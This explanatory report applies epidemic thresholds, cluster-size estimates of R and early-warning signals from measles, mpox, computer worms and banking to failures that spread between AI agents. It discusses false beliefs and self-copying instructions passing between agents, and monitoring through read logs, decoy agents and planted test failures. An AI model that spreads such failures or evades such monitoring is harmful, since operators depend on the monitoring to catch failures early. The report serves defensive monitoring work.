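Measles in the United States is a more recent example, with R estimated from the share of cases that came from other cases within the country. CIDRAP's *Call it what it is* (2026) puts the imported share at roughly 40% in 2001–2011, 10% in 2025 and 6% in early 2026, which implies an R of 0.6, then 0.9, then 0.94. The country lost its measles elimination status in November 2026, according to PBS News' *Can the U.S. regain its measles elimination status?* (2026). Elimination requires that no continuous transmission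 has lasted 12 months, according to CIDRAP's *US ‘highly likely’ to lose measles elimination status this fall, analysis warns*.

An estimate of 0.94 could come from a population that has already crossed the threshold, because this formula can never give an R above 1. It equates R with the share of cases that come from inside, which is below 100% as long as even one case comes from outside. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith note that the upper end of the confidence interval can still exceed 1.

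### Did the mpox estimates predict the 2022 epidemic?

Smallpox vaccination, which also protects against mpox, ended in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 1980. In *Modelling human-to-human transmission of monkeypox*, Grant, Nguyen and Breban (2020) estimated how the loss of immunity would affect transmission. They started from an R of 0.32 in the early 1980s, when about 85% of people were immune. With the other 15% susceptible, R in a population with no immunity would be 0.32/0.15, or about 2.13. A 2011–2012 survey found that immunity had fallen to 60%, which gives an R of 2.13 × 0.4 = 0.85 (uncertainty bounds 0.51 to 1.25). In countries with even less immunity, they expected an R of 1.10 to 2.40 and concluded that mpox could become endemic there.

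The second figure comes from a blood survey and an equation, so it isn't evidence that clusters had grown. *Detecting Differential Transmissibilities That Affect the Size of Self-Limited Outbreaks* recounts that earlier analysts drew the opposite conclusion from the 1980s surveillance, expecting that mpox could not sustain itself even once immunity waned. The conclusions may differ because Grant and colleagues assumed that people mixed evenly. If the people around each case were mostly unvaccinated, R was already near its maximum in the 1980s, and the loss of immunity elsewhere would have raised it much less.

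Mpox did become widespread in 2022, with more than 30,000 cases in over 80 countries by 10 August. It spread mainly through sexual contact between men, a route that neither set of estimates had identified. Endo, Murayama and colleagues (2022) modelled this route in *Heavy-tailed sexual contact networks and monkeypox epidemiology in the global outbreak, 2022*, using British survey data on numbers of sexual partners. A small number of men had very many partners, which put R above 1 in almost every version of the model. Among heterosexual people, R stayed below 1 unless nearly every sexual partnership with an infected person led to infection.

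The model could also explain why earlier imported cases died out. If sexual contact was at least as infectious as living in the same household, one infection acquired through sex between men had a 20–50% chance of causing an outbreak at least as large as the one visible by the end of May 2022. Among people in the general population who caught mpox some other way, it took 50 to 100 or more initial cases to produce a 1–20% chance of such an outbreak. Countries outside endemic regions had documented only about 100 imported cases before May 2022. The small clusters came mostly from settings where R was low, so they provided almost no information about the sexual network where it was high.

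Sustained spread had begun long before. Parker, Omah and colleagues (2025), in *Genomics reveals zoonotic and sustained human mpox spread in West Africa*, used virus genomes to date its start in Nigeria to about August 2014. The spread went undetected for three years, and the worldwide epidemic came more than seven years after the spread began. The Nigerian virus also belonged to a different branch from the one behind the Congolese estimates.

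Grant and colleagues were right that mpox had become more dangerous, but their model couldn't have predicted how it would spread because it treated the population as evenly mixed. Cluster sizes give an R only for the setting where the clusters arose. For example, tiny clusters among customer-service agents that never read each other's work would be no evidence about how a failure would spread among coding agents that share a repository.

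### How the records can mislead

Incomplete records can make the estimate too high or too low, and the table shows how large the errors can be. The mpox row uses real data, and the others assume even spread.

| Problem with the records | True R | Estimated R |
|---|---|---|
| Half of all cases go unseen, but analysts still link the rest | 0.5 | 0.36 |
| Half of all cases go unseen, and each gap splits a cluster | 0.5 | 0.25 |
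| Larger clusters are proportionally more likely to come to light | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Observation ends after five generations | 0.9 | 0.79 |
| Observation ends after five generations | 1.2 | 0.90 |
| Separate introductions of mpox count as transmission | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Surveillance can realistically miss about half the cases in an outbreak. Sierra Leone confirmed more than 5,000 mpox cases between January and August 2025, and *Genomic epidemiology of the 2025 mpox epidemic in Sierra Leone* estimated that the true number was nearly twice the official count. When cases are missed at random, clusters look smaller than they are. But if investigators trace every contact once they notice a cluster, they find most of the large clusters in full and miss many small ones, so the estimate of R comes out too high. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith found that estimates remain reasonably accurate when surveillance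 detects at least 80% of cases.

The most dangerous error in the table is estimating 1.2 as 0.90, because a failure that is already spreading out of control then looks contained. This happens when its clusters haven't had time to grow. A better method is to calculate the probability that each cluster would have reached its current size by the cut-off date. *Real-time monitoring the transmission potential of COVID-19 in Singapore, March 2020* adjusted its calculation in this way for clusters that might still have been growing on 17 March. Leaving out unfinished clusters doesn't solve the problem, since finished clusters are disproportionately small.

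The mpox row comes from Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith's data, which contained 209 cases in 125 groups close together in time and place. Some groups included several people who had each caught the virus from an animal, so the 125 groups contained 147 clusters, each with one original case. Counting 147 original cases gives an R of 62/209 = 0.30, while treating each group as one cluster gives 84/209 = 0.40. This error could be far larger with AI agents. If a faulty model update makes 500 agents fail on the same day, an analyst who treats them as one cluster will estimate R at 0.998 (1 − 1/500), but the true R is zero because no agent passed the failure to another.

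Publicity creates a similar problem. The invented package name react-codeshift reached 237 repositories, and if they all belong to one cluster, the formula gives an R of 0.996. That estimate is nearly meaningless, because Eriksen's case is known because it spread so far. Epidemiologists faced the same problem with the measles outbreak that began at Disneyland in California. *Assessing Measles Transmission in the United States Following a Large Outbreak* excluded the initial spread in the park and followed what happened after the people infected there went home.

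A high R can also go undetected in small groups. A failure confined to a team of ten agents can't produce a cluster of more than ten, however easily it spreads within the team. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith found fewer very large clusters in the mpox data than their model predicted, and suspected that households might have run out of people to infect.

### What an AI incident record would need

For each affected agent, the essential thing to record is which message, file or note carried the failure and which agent produced that item, or that the agent originated the failure itself. Even a partial record would be useful, because an operator that can reliably separate original cases from passed-on ones can estimate R from those two counts alone. The number of hops each failure travels also gives an estimate, but a less precise one for the same number of clusters.

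The record also has to include failures that affected only a single agent. These are the least interesting incidents to write up, but leaving them out makes the average cluster size too high and k very hard to estimate. Each entry should include the time of the failure, the model version, and whether someone found it through routine monitoring or by tracing another case. The times show which clusters may still be growing, and the model version helps to expose common causes.

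When epidemiologists can't trace contacts, they can sometimes reconstruct transmission from the pathogen's genome. Parker and colleagues used a pattern of mutations typical of spread between people to show that 105 of 109 sequenced Nigerian cases belonged to the human epidemic, while all nine from Cameroon came from animals. *Estimating the reproduction number and transmission heterogeneity from the size distribution* estimates R from groups of identical genomes. For a 2017 measles outbreak in Italy, the estimate was 0.58, but with only 30 sequences the 95% interval ran from 0.29 to 1.18, which includes the threshold of 1.

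An odd phrase or an invented package name could help trace an AI failure as a pathogen's genome helps trace an infection. It would be a weaker marker, because two copies of the same model can invent the same phrase independently, and an agent that passes on a false belief may reword it completely. A log of what each agent read avoids both problems, and software can record it automatically, which isn't possible for human contacts. But the log has to cover the failure's whole path. If a failure passes through three companies and each sees only its own agents, one cluster is counted as three and the estimate of R falls.

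Operators can also run an experiment that would be unethical with a disease, by planting a harmless test failure hundreds of times in an isolated copy of their system and counting every resulting cluster, including those that end with the first agent. This removes the bias towards publicised cases, provided the copy has the same connections as the real system. Planting single cases can't detect failures that occur only after an agent has read several affected sources, so the log should also list every affected source that an agent had read before it failed.

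## Do general statistical warning signs work?

General statistical warning signs need only a series of numbers, such as how many agents have the failure each hour, whereas estimating R from clusters requires a record of which agent passed the failure to which. The signs rely on critical slowing down, the tendency of a system near a tipping point to take longer to recover from small disturbances. This slowing is easy to detect in long, slowly changing simulations. In real records, the signs have given some early warnings but also many false ones, and in one careful recent test they did about as well as chance.

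### Why recovery slows near a tipping point

Imagine a quantity that random shocks keep pushing away from its normal level while some force pulls it back. Let σ be the strength of the shocks and λ the recovery rate, so that after a single shock the distance from normal shrinks as e^(−λt). If the shocks never stop:

**variance = σ²/(2λ)**

**autocorrelation over one time step = e^(−λ)**

Autocorrelation measures how closely each value resembles the one before it, with 0 for no resemblance and 1 for a perfect match. If λ, the rate at which the system recovers from shocks, falls from 1 to 0.1 while the shock strength σ stays the same, the variance rises tenfold, from 0.5σ² to 5σ², and the autocorrelation rises from 0.37 to 0.90. This happens because the effect of each shock lasts longer, so new shocks add to what remains of old ones. At the tipping point, λ reaches zero and the effects of shocks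 no longer fade.

Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009) argued in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* that the same signs should appear in lakes, the climate and the brain, because very different systems behave alike near a tipping point. An analyst could therefore look for these signs without knowing how the system works. One study they reviewed found that autocorrelation rose before all eight of the abrupt climate changes it examined from the distant past. They also suggested testing a system more directly by disturbing it slightly and timing its recovery.

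### What the tests on diseases found

For a contained failure, the recovery rate is the correction rate multiplied by 1 − R, because operators remove affected agents at the correction rate but each agent causes R new cases before its removal. *Anticipating epidemic transitions with imperfect data* (Brett, O'Dea and colleagues, 2018) gives formulas for the number of cases present at one time. The table applies them to agents, with measurements one average correction time apart. In the first three rows, one original failure occurs per correction time.

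| | Mean | Variance | Variance ÷ mean | Autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R = 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.37 |
| R = 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.61 |
| R = 0.9 | 10 | 100 | 10 | 0.90 |
| R = 0.5, twice as many original failures | 4 | 8 | 2 | 0.61 |

The variance rises faster than in the simple model because the shocks also grow with the number of affected agents. Variance divided by mean is 1/(1 − R), which is also the average cluster size, so in theory one can estimate R from a plain count of affected agents, without any tracing. The last row shows that extra original failures, which heavier use would cause, raise the mean and variance but not their ratio or the autocorrelation. As with cluster sizes, though, a faulty update that makes many agents fail together would inflate the estimate of R.

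Brett and colleagues tested ten signs on simulated case reports for a population of a million. R rose from 0 to 1 over 20 years in 1,000 simulations and stayed at 0 in another 1,000. They scored each sign by the chance that it trended upward more strongly in a randomly chosen simulation with rising R than in one with constant R, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. The mean and variance scored close to 1 even when most cases went unreported, provided that reporting errors weren't extremely uneven. Autocorrelation scored above 0.77 when more than a third of cases were reported and errors were fairly even. With poorer reporting, it was reliable only if each report covered at least one generation of the disease. Three of the ten signs were unreliable.

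These scores probably overstate how useful the signs would be. Brett and colleagues acknowledge that a disease with no transmission makes an easy comparison, although a constant R of 0.5 gave similar results. The average also did as well as the variance, so anyone watching the number of cases would have seen the same warning.

More demanding simulations gave weaker results. O'Regan and Drake (2013), in *Theory of early warning signals of disease emergence and leading indicators of elimination*, tested an algorithm that updates the warning signs as reports arrive. The algorithm anticipated the end of a disease much better than its emergence. One likely reason is that an emerging disease has few cases, and chance dominates small counts. *Detecting critical slowing down in high-dimensional epidemiological systems* (2020) simulated a measles-like disease while vaccine uptake fell from 92% to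 70% over 15 years. It found critical slowing down before the disease returned, but variance and autocorrelation became predictive only about two years beforehand, according to a review by Southall, Brett and colleagues (2021), *Early warning signals of infectious disease transitions*.

*Anticipating infectious disease re-emergence and elimination* (Tredennick, O'Dea and colleagues, 2022) reports that few studies document slowing down in real disease records. Southall and colleagues report one from Kericho, Kenya, where autocorrelation gave 24 months' warning of a malaria resurgence and variance gave six. Nobody had tried the method on places where malaria did not return, so its false alarm rate is unknown.

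### Classifiers trained on simulations

A classifier learns from labelled examples which patterns come before a tipping point. One method in Southall and colleagues' review combines several signs into a single score, with weights learned from simulated epidemics. It detected the return of whooping cough in every US state where the disease returned, but gave false alarms in 30–50% of states. It also gave 30 days' warning of the main plague outbreak in Madagascar, using daily case counts.

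Bury and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning for early warning signals of tipping points*, trained a neural network on many kinds of simulated systems, so it needed no past examples from the system of interest. It detected more tipping points than the standard warning signs did, with fewer false alarms, and predicted some features of the state that would follow. Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026), in *From trends to optimized forecasts*, confirm that such classifiers can give longer warnings, but note that they still tend to give false alarms on cases unlike their training data. Newer models that also learn from examples supplied at the time of use have worked reasonably well on other kinds of tipping.

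There are few recorded tipping points in populations of AI agents, so a classifier for them would also need training on simulated examples. It would need training on many harmless changes too, such as a rise in reporting or a busy week, or it could misclassify them as signs of approaching danger.

### Why the signs can mislead

Tests on past events can make the signs look better than they are. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, simulated an animal population in constant conditions, with no tipping point approaching, and selected 266 runs in which it happened to die out. Variance and autocorrelation tended to rise before these collapses. A population that collapses by chance has to move away from its normal level in a quick series of unlucky steps, and those steps resemble slow recovery. Although these populations did collapse, Boettiger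 and Hastings point out that collapse was still unlikely when the signs appeared, because the pull back to normal had not weakened.

This objection applies to the eight ancient climate changes, because researchers chose them knowing that a change had occurred. It also applies to any study of AI incidents that looks only at the ones that became widespread. Boettiger and Hastings offer two partial remedies. The first is to fit a specific model of an approaching tipping point. Their model detected no approaching tipping point in any of the 266 runs, although they warn that such models may not be immune to the bias. The second is to run experiments on many copies of a system, which avoids the problem if researchers count every copy, including those where nothing happens.

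The choice of method can also reverse the trend in a warning sign. Analysts usually calculate these signs over a moving window, after subtracting the long-term trend from the data. Southall and colleagues did this for whooping cough in Vermont from 1992 to 2007. The variance rose when the window covered 15–55% of the record and fell strongly when it was longer. In Mississippi, the variance clearly rose when the average across all states was subtracted, but showed almost no trend when a moving average of the state's own cases was subtracted. Du Plessis and colleagues recommend checking the result with several methods of removing the long-term trend. This guards against choosing a method because it gives a convenient result, but when the methods disagree, as in Mississippi, the analyst is left without an answer.

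False alarms can also come from shocks. A single large shock raises variance more readily than autocorrelation, so *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025) recommends waiting until both rise. But both can rise with no tipping point nearby if successive shocks are correlated and their pattern changes over time, as *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) explains. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems that always show these warning signs and never tip.

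The signs can also be missing before a collapse, as Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos found in simple ecological models (*Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, 2013). In a system with many variables, recovery from disturbances may slow in only one combination of them, and *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that stable behaviour in other combinations can hide this. For example, the number of agent errors might look steady while false notes take longer and longer to disappear from shared files.

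Large shocks can tip a system into a different state without critical slowing down, and so can changes too fast for it to follow. *Overlapping timescales obscure early warning signals of the second COVID-19 wave* attributes the poor signals before that wave to a lack of separation between fast and slow changes. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions* reports that variability rose before stock market crashes without critical slowing down.

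*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) examines several of these problems in honeybee colonies. The researchers first showed that standard models of colony collapse have the same type of tipping point as an epidemic at R = 1. In simulations, the warning signs became statistically significant after about 1,600 days of data, and one-year records gave no lasting signal however often the researchers sampled them.

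They then examined ten real hives in Italy, five of which collapsed after a mite infestation. For temperatures recorded every 20 minutes, variance scored 0.53 and autocorrelation 0.38, on the same scale as Brett and colleagues' scores. Average temperature scored highest, at 0.66. A simple average again did at least as well as the signs of slowing down, although ten hives are too few for precise scores and temperature is an imperfect measure of a colony's strength.

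*Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (2026) recommends treating statistical warning signs as hypotheses to investigate. An AI operator could respond to an alarm by tracing a sample of recent failures, which is much less disruptive than shutting agents down.

### Gradual growth and sudden releases

Du Plessis and colleagues list the conditions the standard method requires. The system must move slowly and in a consistent direction towards the point where its normal state becomes unstable. Random shocks must be small and simple, and the data must be frequent and accurate enough to measure the recovery rate. The application of these conditions to AI agents below is inferred from the theory, not from tests on agents.

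Growth in agent use could meet the conditions if it slowly raises R, for instance because each agent reads the output of a growing number of others. Whether the signs then appear in time depends on how quickly operators correct failures. Under ideal conditions, distinguishing an R of 0.8 from 0.9 by autocorrelation takes about 280 average correction times of data at each value. In total, that is about three years of data if correction takes two days, or four days if it takes ten minutes. Recording more often barely helps, since even continuous measurement would need about 240 correction times at each value.

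Operators with many separate teams of agents could gather data faster by comparing teams. *A theory of spatial early warning signals for tipping points on complex networks* (2026) studies warning signs based on differences between many parts of a system at one moment, rather than on a long record of the whole system. In principle, a hundred similar, independent teams could supply data almost a hundred times as fast as one. But teams that run the same model and receive updates on the same day are not independent, so the real gain would be smaller.

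A new model or a changed default setting violates the assumption that conditions change slowly. The previous day's fluctuations reflect the old R and contain no information about the new one, so better statistics would not help. Scheffer and colleagues say that the warning signs can't detect a shift caused by a fast, permanent change in outside conditions.

Scheffer and colleagues' more direct test might help if developers run it before the release. They could plant the test failures described earlier in a copy of the system that already runs the new model, then time how quickly the number of affected agents falls. That number would halve in about 1.4 correction times at an R of 0.5 and in about 6.9 at an R of 0.9. It would tend to grow if R were above 1.

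A staged release could also make the step more gradual. Suppose a failure spreads only among agents that use the new model and would have an R of 2 if all agents used that model. With random contacts, R would be 0.5 when a quarter of agents used it and 1 when half did. But developers would have to hold each stage for hundreds of correction times to see a reliable trend in the fluctuations, so planting test failures at each stage would usually be faster.

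Even gradual growth may give no warning if agents adopt a failure only after seeing it in several sources. In the earlier hourly reading example, where the tipping point is 23%, a failure that has reached 1% of agents falls to 0.06% an hour later. This recovery is almost immediate, so it doesn't reveal the tipping point. Recovery would slow only if agents also kept producing the failure on their own. If 2% of agents did so each hour, the autocorrelation from one hour to the next would be about 0.26. At 5% it would be 0.90, and just above 5% the failure would spread to the whole population.

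## What gave warning before computer worms spread?

Computer worms are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine over a network without human help. The worms that became widespread had an R far above 1 from the moment of release, so they never approached the threshold slowly enough to produce statistical warning signs. Weeks or months before an outbreak, defenders could instead count the machines that still had the flaw the worm would exploit. They could also watch the worm's growth after its release, but that left them hours at best and seconds at worst.

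### Computer viruses and the epidemic threshold

In 1991 the IBM researchers Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White applied epidemic thresholds to computer viruses, which then spread mainly when people exchanged floppy disks. *Computer Viruses* (White, Kephart and Chess, 1995) summarises their model, in which R is a virus's birth rate (how often an infected computer infects another) divided by its death rate (how often users find and remove it). In simulations of 100 computers, a virus with an R of 5 spread and then levelled off, while one with an R of 0.9 soon died out.

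IBM also recorded virus incidents among several hundred thousand real PCs, and the model explained fairly well how individual viruses fared. By the end of 1991, the Stoned and Joshi viruses were becoming more common, Bouncing Ball was steady, and Brain had almost disappeared. Kephart and White report in *How Prevalent are Computer Viruses?* that more than 700 viruses existed, but only 15–20% of them had ever appeared in an incident. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) attributes this partly to many viruses being below the threshold.

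The model was less accurate about how fast viruses spread and how common they became. It predicts exponential growth at first, but actual growth was closer to linear. It also predicts that a virus will level off at a share of 1 − 1/R of all computers. To level off at 1%, a virus would need an R of about 1.01, and it is unlikely that many viruses were that close to the threshold of 1. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* suggests that growth was slow because people exchanged software mostly within small circles. In well-protected companies, infections may also have stayed rare because staff who found one infected machine checked its neighbours.

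In IBM's sample, the average incident shrank from 3.4 PCs to 1.6 after companies introduced anti-virus software, training and central reporting. R therefore fell from about 0.7 to 0.4 under the cluster-size formula, R = 1 − 1/m. These values are rough and probably low, because IBM gave an incident a size of zero if someone caught the virus before it infected a PC. Kephart and White concluded that their sample was below the threshold, although some of the same viruses were above it outside the sample.

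According to White and colleagues, changes in how people used computers mattered more worldwide than anti-virus software. The Brain virus could spread easily while people started their PCs from floppy disks, and it declined once most PCs had hard disks. This evidence is informal because Brain declined before IBM kept accurate records, but it suggests that a change in equipment can move a population across the threshold.

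Early forecasts from growth curves were poor. Kephart and White fitted an exponential curve to incidents from the first three quarters of 1990. It predicted a ninefold rise by the end of 1991, but the actual rise was 2.5-fold. In early 1992, newspapers and broadcasters warned that the Michelangelo virus would wipe hundreds of thousands or even millions of computers on 6 March. Virus reports rose to record levels in the two weeks beforehand, but only because so many people were checking. They found the Stoned virus about three times as often as Michelangelo, and the predicted disaster didn't happen.

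### Code Red: a month of structural warning

On 18 June 2001 a security company disclosed a flaw in Microsoft's web server software, and Microsoft released a patch eight days later. The first version of the Code Red worm appeared on 12 July. It spread slowly because every copy tried the same list of addresses, so most attempts reached machines it had already infected or could not infect. On 19 July someone released a version that chose addresses at random. Moore, Shannon and claffy found in *Code-Red* that this version infected 359,104 machines in less than 14 hours, at a peak of 2,000 a minute.

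The two versions used the same flaw and faced much the same set of vulnerable machines, but a small change to the worm was enough to make a contained failure widespread. Anyone who judged the danger from the first version's slow spread would have been badly wrong a week later. A count of unpatched machines would have shown how large an outbreak was possible.

Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, described the outbreak with the logistic equation, a standard model of growth in a limited population:

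**da/dt = Ka(1 − a), which gives a = 1/(1 + e^(−K(t − T)))**

Here a is the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected, K is the number of machines each infected machine infects per hour at the start, and T is the time at which half are infected. The factor 1 − a slows the growth as the worm runs out of new targets. Fitting the curve to the hourly number of infection attempts at one organisation gave a K of 1.8. At that rate, the infected share takes about two and a half hours to grow from 1% to 50%.

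R is K multiplied by the time a machine stays infected, so operators would have had to clean each machine within 33 minutes of infection, on average, to keep Code Red's R below 1. If they had taken a day, R would have been about 43, and they would have needed to patch almost 98% of the vulnerable machines beforehand to bring it below 1. Patching half of them would have slowed the worm but not stopped it.

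The worm stopped spreading at midnight on 19 July, as programmed, and resumed on 1 August. This time K was about 0.7. A worm that picks addresses at random finds vulnerable machines at a rate proportional to their number, so Staniford and colleagues inferred that more than half of those machines had been fixed.

Direct counts gave a different result. Moore and colleagues tested 10,000 of the originally infected machines each day and found that only 32% had the patch just before 1 August, despite heavy news coverage. The share rose to 64% after the worm returned. They also saw about 275,000 infected addresses on 1 August, only a quarter fewer than in July. Some of the difference may be because owners had switched off machines or internet providers had blocked them, which would slow the worm without patching the machines.

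Counting addresses can also overstate the number of infected machines, because many providers give a computer a new address each time it connects. Between 2 and 16 August, Moore and colleagues saw two million infected addresses, but never more than 143,000 active within the same ten minutes. An operator could overcount AI agents in the same way by treating every new session as a new agent.

### Slammer: a growth curve nobody could use

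The Slammer worm began to spread on 25 January 2003 through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds during the first minute, and that the worm reached over 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. It infected at least 75,000 machines and disrupted flights and cash machines. Slammer spread much faster than Code Red because it could send out copies without waiting for replies.

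At a doubling time of 8.5 seconds, growth from 1% to 50% takes less than a minute. Congestion from the worm's own traffic slowed it after about three minutes, but administrators still had too little time to read an alert, work out what was happening and block the traffic. To keep R below 1 by cleaning machines, they would have had to clean them within about 12 seconds of infection.

Many sites blocked the worm's traffic within an hour, which is quick for a human response. Blocking it was unusually easy because the traffic had a clear signature and used a channel that few other programs needed. The blocks relieved congestion, but Moore and colleagues found that even the earliest came long after the worm had infected almost every susceptible machine.

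The vulnerability that Slammer exploited had been a known warning sign for about six months, because Microsoft had released a patch by July 2002. The number of vulnerable machines was a less reliable guide than experts had thought. They had believed that groups of fewer than about 20,000 machines were too sparse for a worm to find, but a worm as fast as Slammer could infect a group that small in under an hour.

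### Detecting the trend early

A network telescope is a block of internet addresses that no computer uses. Nobody has a legitimate reason to contact them, so a worm that tries addresses at random stands out. The telescope also receives a predictable share of all such attempts, which lets researchers estimate the worm's activity across the whole internet.

Zou, Gao and colleagues (2003), in *Monitoring and Early Warning for Internet Worms*, proposed a system based on about a million unused addresses, or one in 4,096 of all those available. Their simulated Code Red machines made 358 attempts a minute, so each would reach the telescope about once every 11 minutes. The number of machines seen therefore lags behind the number infected, and they derived a correction:

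**infected machines ≈ machines seen so far + (newly seen machines ÷ chance of seeing an unseen one)**

In this example the chance is about 8.4% a minute. If the telescope has seen 500 machines and 42 new ones appear in the next minute, about 1,000 machines are infected.

Zou and colleagues looked for steady exponential growth, because harmless surges would also trigger an alarm set to a fixed traffic level. When traffic stayed above twice its usual level for three intervals in a row, their system began to estimate α, the number of machines each infected machine infects per interval. It used a Kalman filter, a standard method for updating an estimate as noisy measurements arrive. The estimate should be stable and positive if a worm is in its early spread, and should hover around zero or fail to settle if the surge is harmless.

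The filter detected both Code Red and Slammer when they had infected 1–2% of vulnerable machines. Code Red took at least two more hours to infect half of them. The filter detected Slammer about 45 seconds after its release, but the worm would have reached half of its targets within another minute. Zou and colleagues concluded that only an automatic response could stop such a fast worm.

These results come from simulations. The researchers extrapolated the background traffic for Code Red from one smaller network and reused it for the Slammer test. They ran the Code Red simulation 100 times but report no tests on harmless surges alone, so the false alarm rate is unknown. They assumed that only worms cause exponential growth in this traffic. An attacker could also create false alarms by contacting the monitored addresses.

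Telescopes work best when worms choose targets at random. Code Red II, a worm released in August 2001 and unrelated to the original Code Red, sent only one attempt in eight to a random address anywhere on the internet and the rest to addresses near the infected machine. Moore and colleagues saw no change in their telescope's traffic when the worm began to spread. A worm that starts with a list of known targets can also avoid the telescope until it has used up the list.

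### WannaCry and the worms that never came

WannaCry, a worm that encrypted people's files and demanded payment, followed a sequence that gave defenders almost two months to prepare:

- **14 March 2017:** Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in Windows file sharing. From then on, organisations could count their unpatched machines, and outside researchers could estimate how many were exposed to the internet.
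- **14 April 2017:** A group called the Shadow Brokers published a working exploit, which made an attack much easier. In the following two weeks, researchers found tens of thousands of machines on which attackers had already installed a back door from the same leak.
- **12 May 2017:** WannaCry began to spread and infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. A researcher found a way to halt it the same day.

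The number of unpatched machines was a useful indicator on all three dates, and it became more urgent once the exploit was published. By May, observers could also see that attackers were using the leaked tools. But many organisations did not count their unpatched machines. The UK's National Audit Office later found that the health service had told hospitals in March and April to install the patch, but the health department had no formal way to check whether they had.

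| | Code Red | Slammer | WannaCry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch available | 26 June 2001 | By July 2002 | 14 March 2017 |
| Main outbreak | 19 July 2001 | 25 January 2003 | 12 May 2017 |
| Time to patch | 23 days | About 6 months | 59 days |
| Growth from 1% to 50% infected | About 2.5 hours | Under 1 minute at the initial rate | – |

The same structural warning has appeared when no large worm followed. In May 2019 Microsoft patched a flaw in Windows remote access, known as BlueKeep, and warned that a worm could exploit it as WannaCry had exploited the earlier flaw. Two weeks later the security researcher Robert Graham found about 950,000 vulnerable machines on the internet. A working exploit became public in September, and attackers used it in November to install cryptocurrency-mining software, but no large worm appeared. Flaws in Windows file sharing and in Microsoft's domain name server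 software raised similar fears in 2020, but they didn't lead to a large worm either.

An alarm triggered by a suitable flaw and many unpatched machines would have correctly predicted Code Red, Slammer and WannaCry, but it would have been false in these three later cases. The real share of false alarms is probably higher than half, since outbreaks are easier to remember than worms that never appeared. Some warnings may have prevented outbreaks by persuading people to patch, but several hundred thousand machines remained vulnerable to BlueKeep months after the patch. An outbreak also requires someone to write a reliable worm and release it, which a count of vulnerable machines can't predict.

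False alarms matter less when the response causes little disruption. Installing a patch is usually worthwhile even if no worm appears, but it would not be worthwhile to disconnect a hospital's computers every time a serious flaw becomes public.

### What carries over to AI agents

The closest equivalent of the number of unpatched computers is the number of agents that would adopt a particular failure. Operators could estimate it by testing how often each combination of model, instructions and tools adopts the failure, multiplying that rate by the number of agents that use the combination, and adding the results. This is harder than scanning for a missing patch, because a computer either has a given flaw or doesn't, while an agent may adopt a failure in one conversation and reject it in the next. An agent may also need to encounter some failures from several sources before adopting them, whereas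 a worm needs only one successful contact.

Structural warnings might predict outbreaks better for agents than for worms in one respect. An attacker has to start a worm outbreak, but a large population of agents will eventually produce first cases without one.

Fixing agents could be faster or slower than patching computers. The provider of a hosted model can change it for all customers at once, which nobody could do for the web servers that Code Red infected. But a fix that stops one wording of an instruction may fail against another. Copies of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, are more like PCs because their users decide whether to update them.

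The kind of signature that made Slammer easy to block would be little use against a false belief or an instruction that copies itself between agents, because agents can reword what they pass on. A worm that uses a language model to choose its next step could also vary its behaviour from one machine to the next.

Operators could build something like a network telescope from decoy agents, inboxes or files that no legitimate task requires. Agents don't usually contact random addresses, though, so a decoy would detect a failure only if it were somewhere affected agents were likely to look. Like Code Red II, a failure that spread within a single team could miss every decoy outside it. Monitoring what agents send would cover more of the paths by which a failure could spread. Zou and colleagues similarly recommended combining monitors for traffic entering networks with monitors for traffic leaving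 them.

A trend filter would have to track failures as a share of tasks, since agent traffic can also grow exponentially through ordinary use. The time available to respond would depend on how quickly affected agents pass the failure on. If the number of affected agents doubled every ten minutes, it would grow from 1% to 50% of those susceptible in a little over an hour. People might be able to respond in that time if they had already agreed which connections to cut. If the number doubled every ten seconds, close to Slammer's rate, software would have to cut those connections without waiting for approval.

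## What gave warning before financial contagion?

Financial contagion occurs when losses at one bank or fund cause others to fail. Years before the crisis of 2007–2008, credit had outgrown the economy, hedge funds had crowded into similar investments, and the pattern of loans between Dutch banks had begun to shift. These slow changes were measurable, but none indicated when the crisis would come, and researchers identified the last two only afterwards. Warning signs based on daily market prices were less reliable, because they produced many false alarms and their results depended on the method used.

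### How one default causes another

Allen and Gale (2000), in *Financial Contagion*, modelled contagion through direct exposures, the claims that banks hold on one another. When a bank fails, its lenders lose part of what they lent. In simplified form, a lender fails too if the loss is greater than its capital, which is what it owns minus what it owes:

**loan × (1 − share recovered) > capital**

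Suppose banks A, B and C each have $5 million in capital, and A goes bankrupt owing $12 million to other banks. The table compares what happens if A borrowed all of it from B with what happens if A borrowed half from B and half from C.

| Share recovered from A | A borrowed only from B | A borrowed equally from B and C |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | B loses $3m and survives | Each loses $1.5m and survives |
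| 50% | B loses $6m and fails | Each loses $3m and survives |
| 10% | B loses $10.8m and fails, C loses nothing | Each loses $5.4m and fails |

The failure can also spread along a chain of lenders. If A had borrowed only from B, and C had lent B $12 million and recovered half, C would lose $6 million and fail too. In Allen and Gale's model, losses grow along such a chain because each failing bank must cash in long-term investments early, at a fraction of their value.

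They applied the same shock, an unexpected demand for cash in one region, to three arrangements of four banking regions:

- **A ring:** Each region holds deposits in the next one. The crisis can bring down all four.
- **A complete network:** Each region holds smaller deposits in all three others. Only the region where the shock occurred fails.
- **Two separate pairs:** Each region holds deposits only in its partner. The crisis can't spread beyond the first pair.

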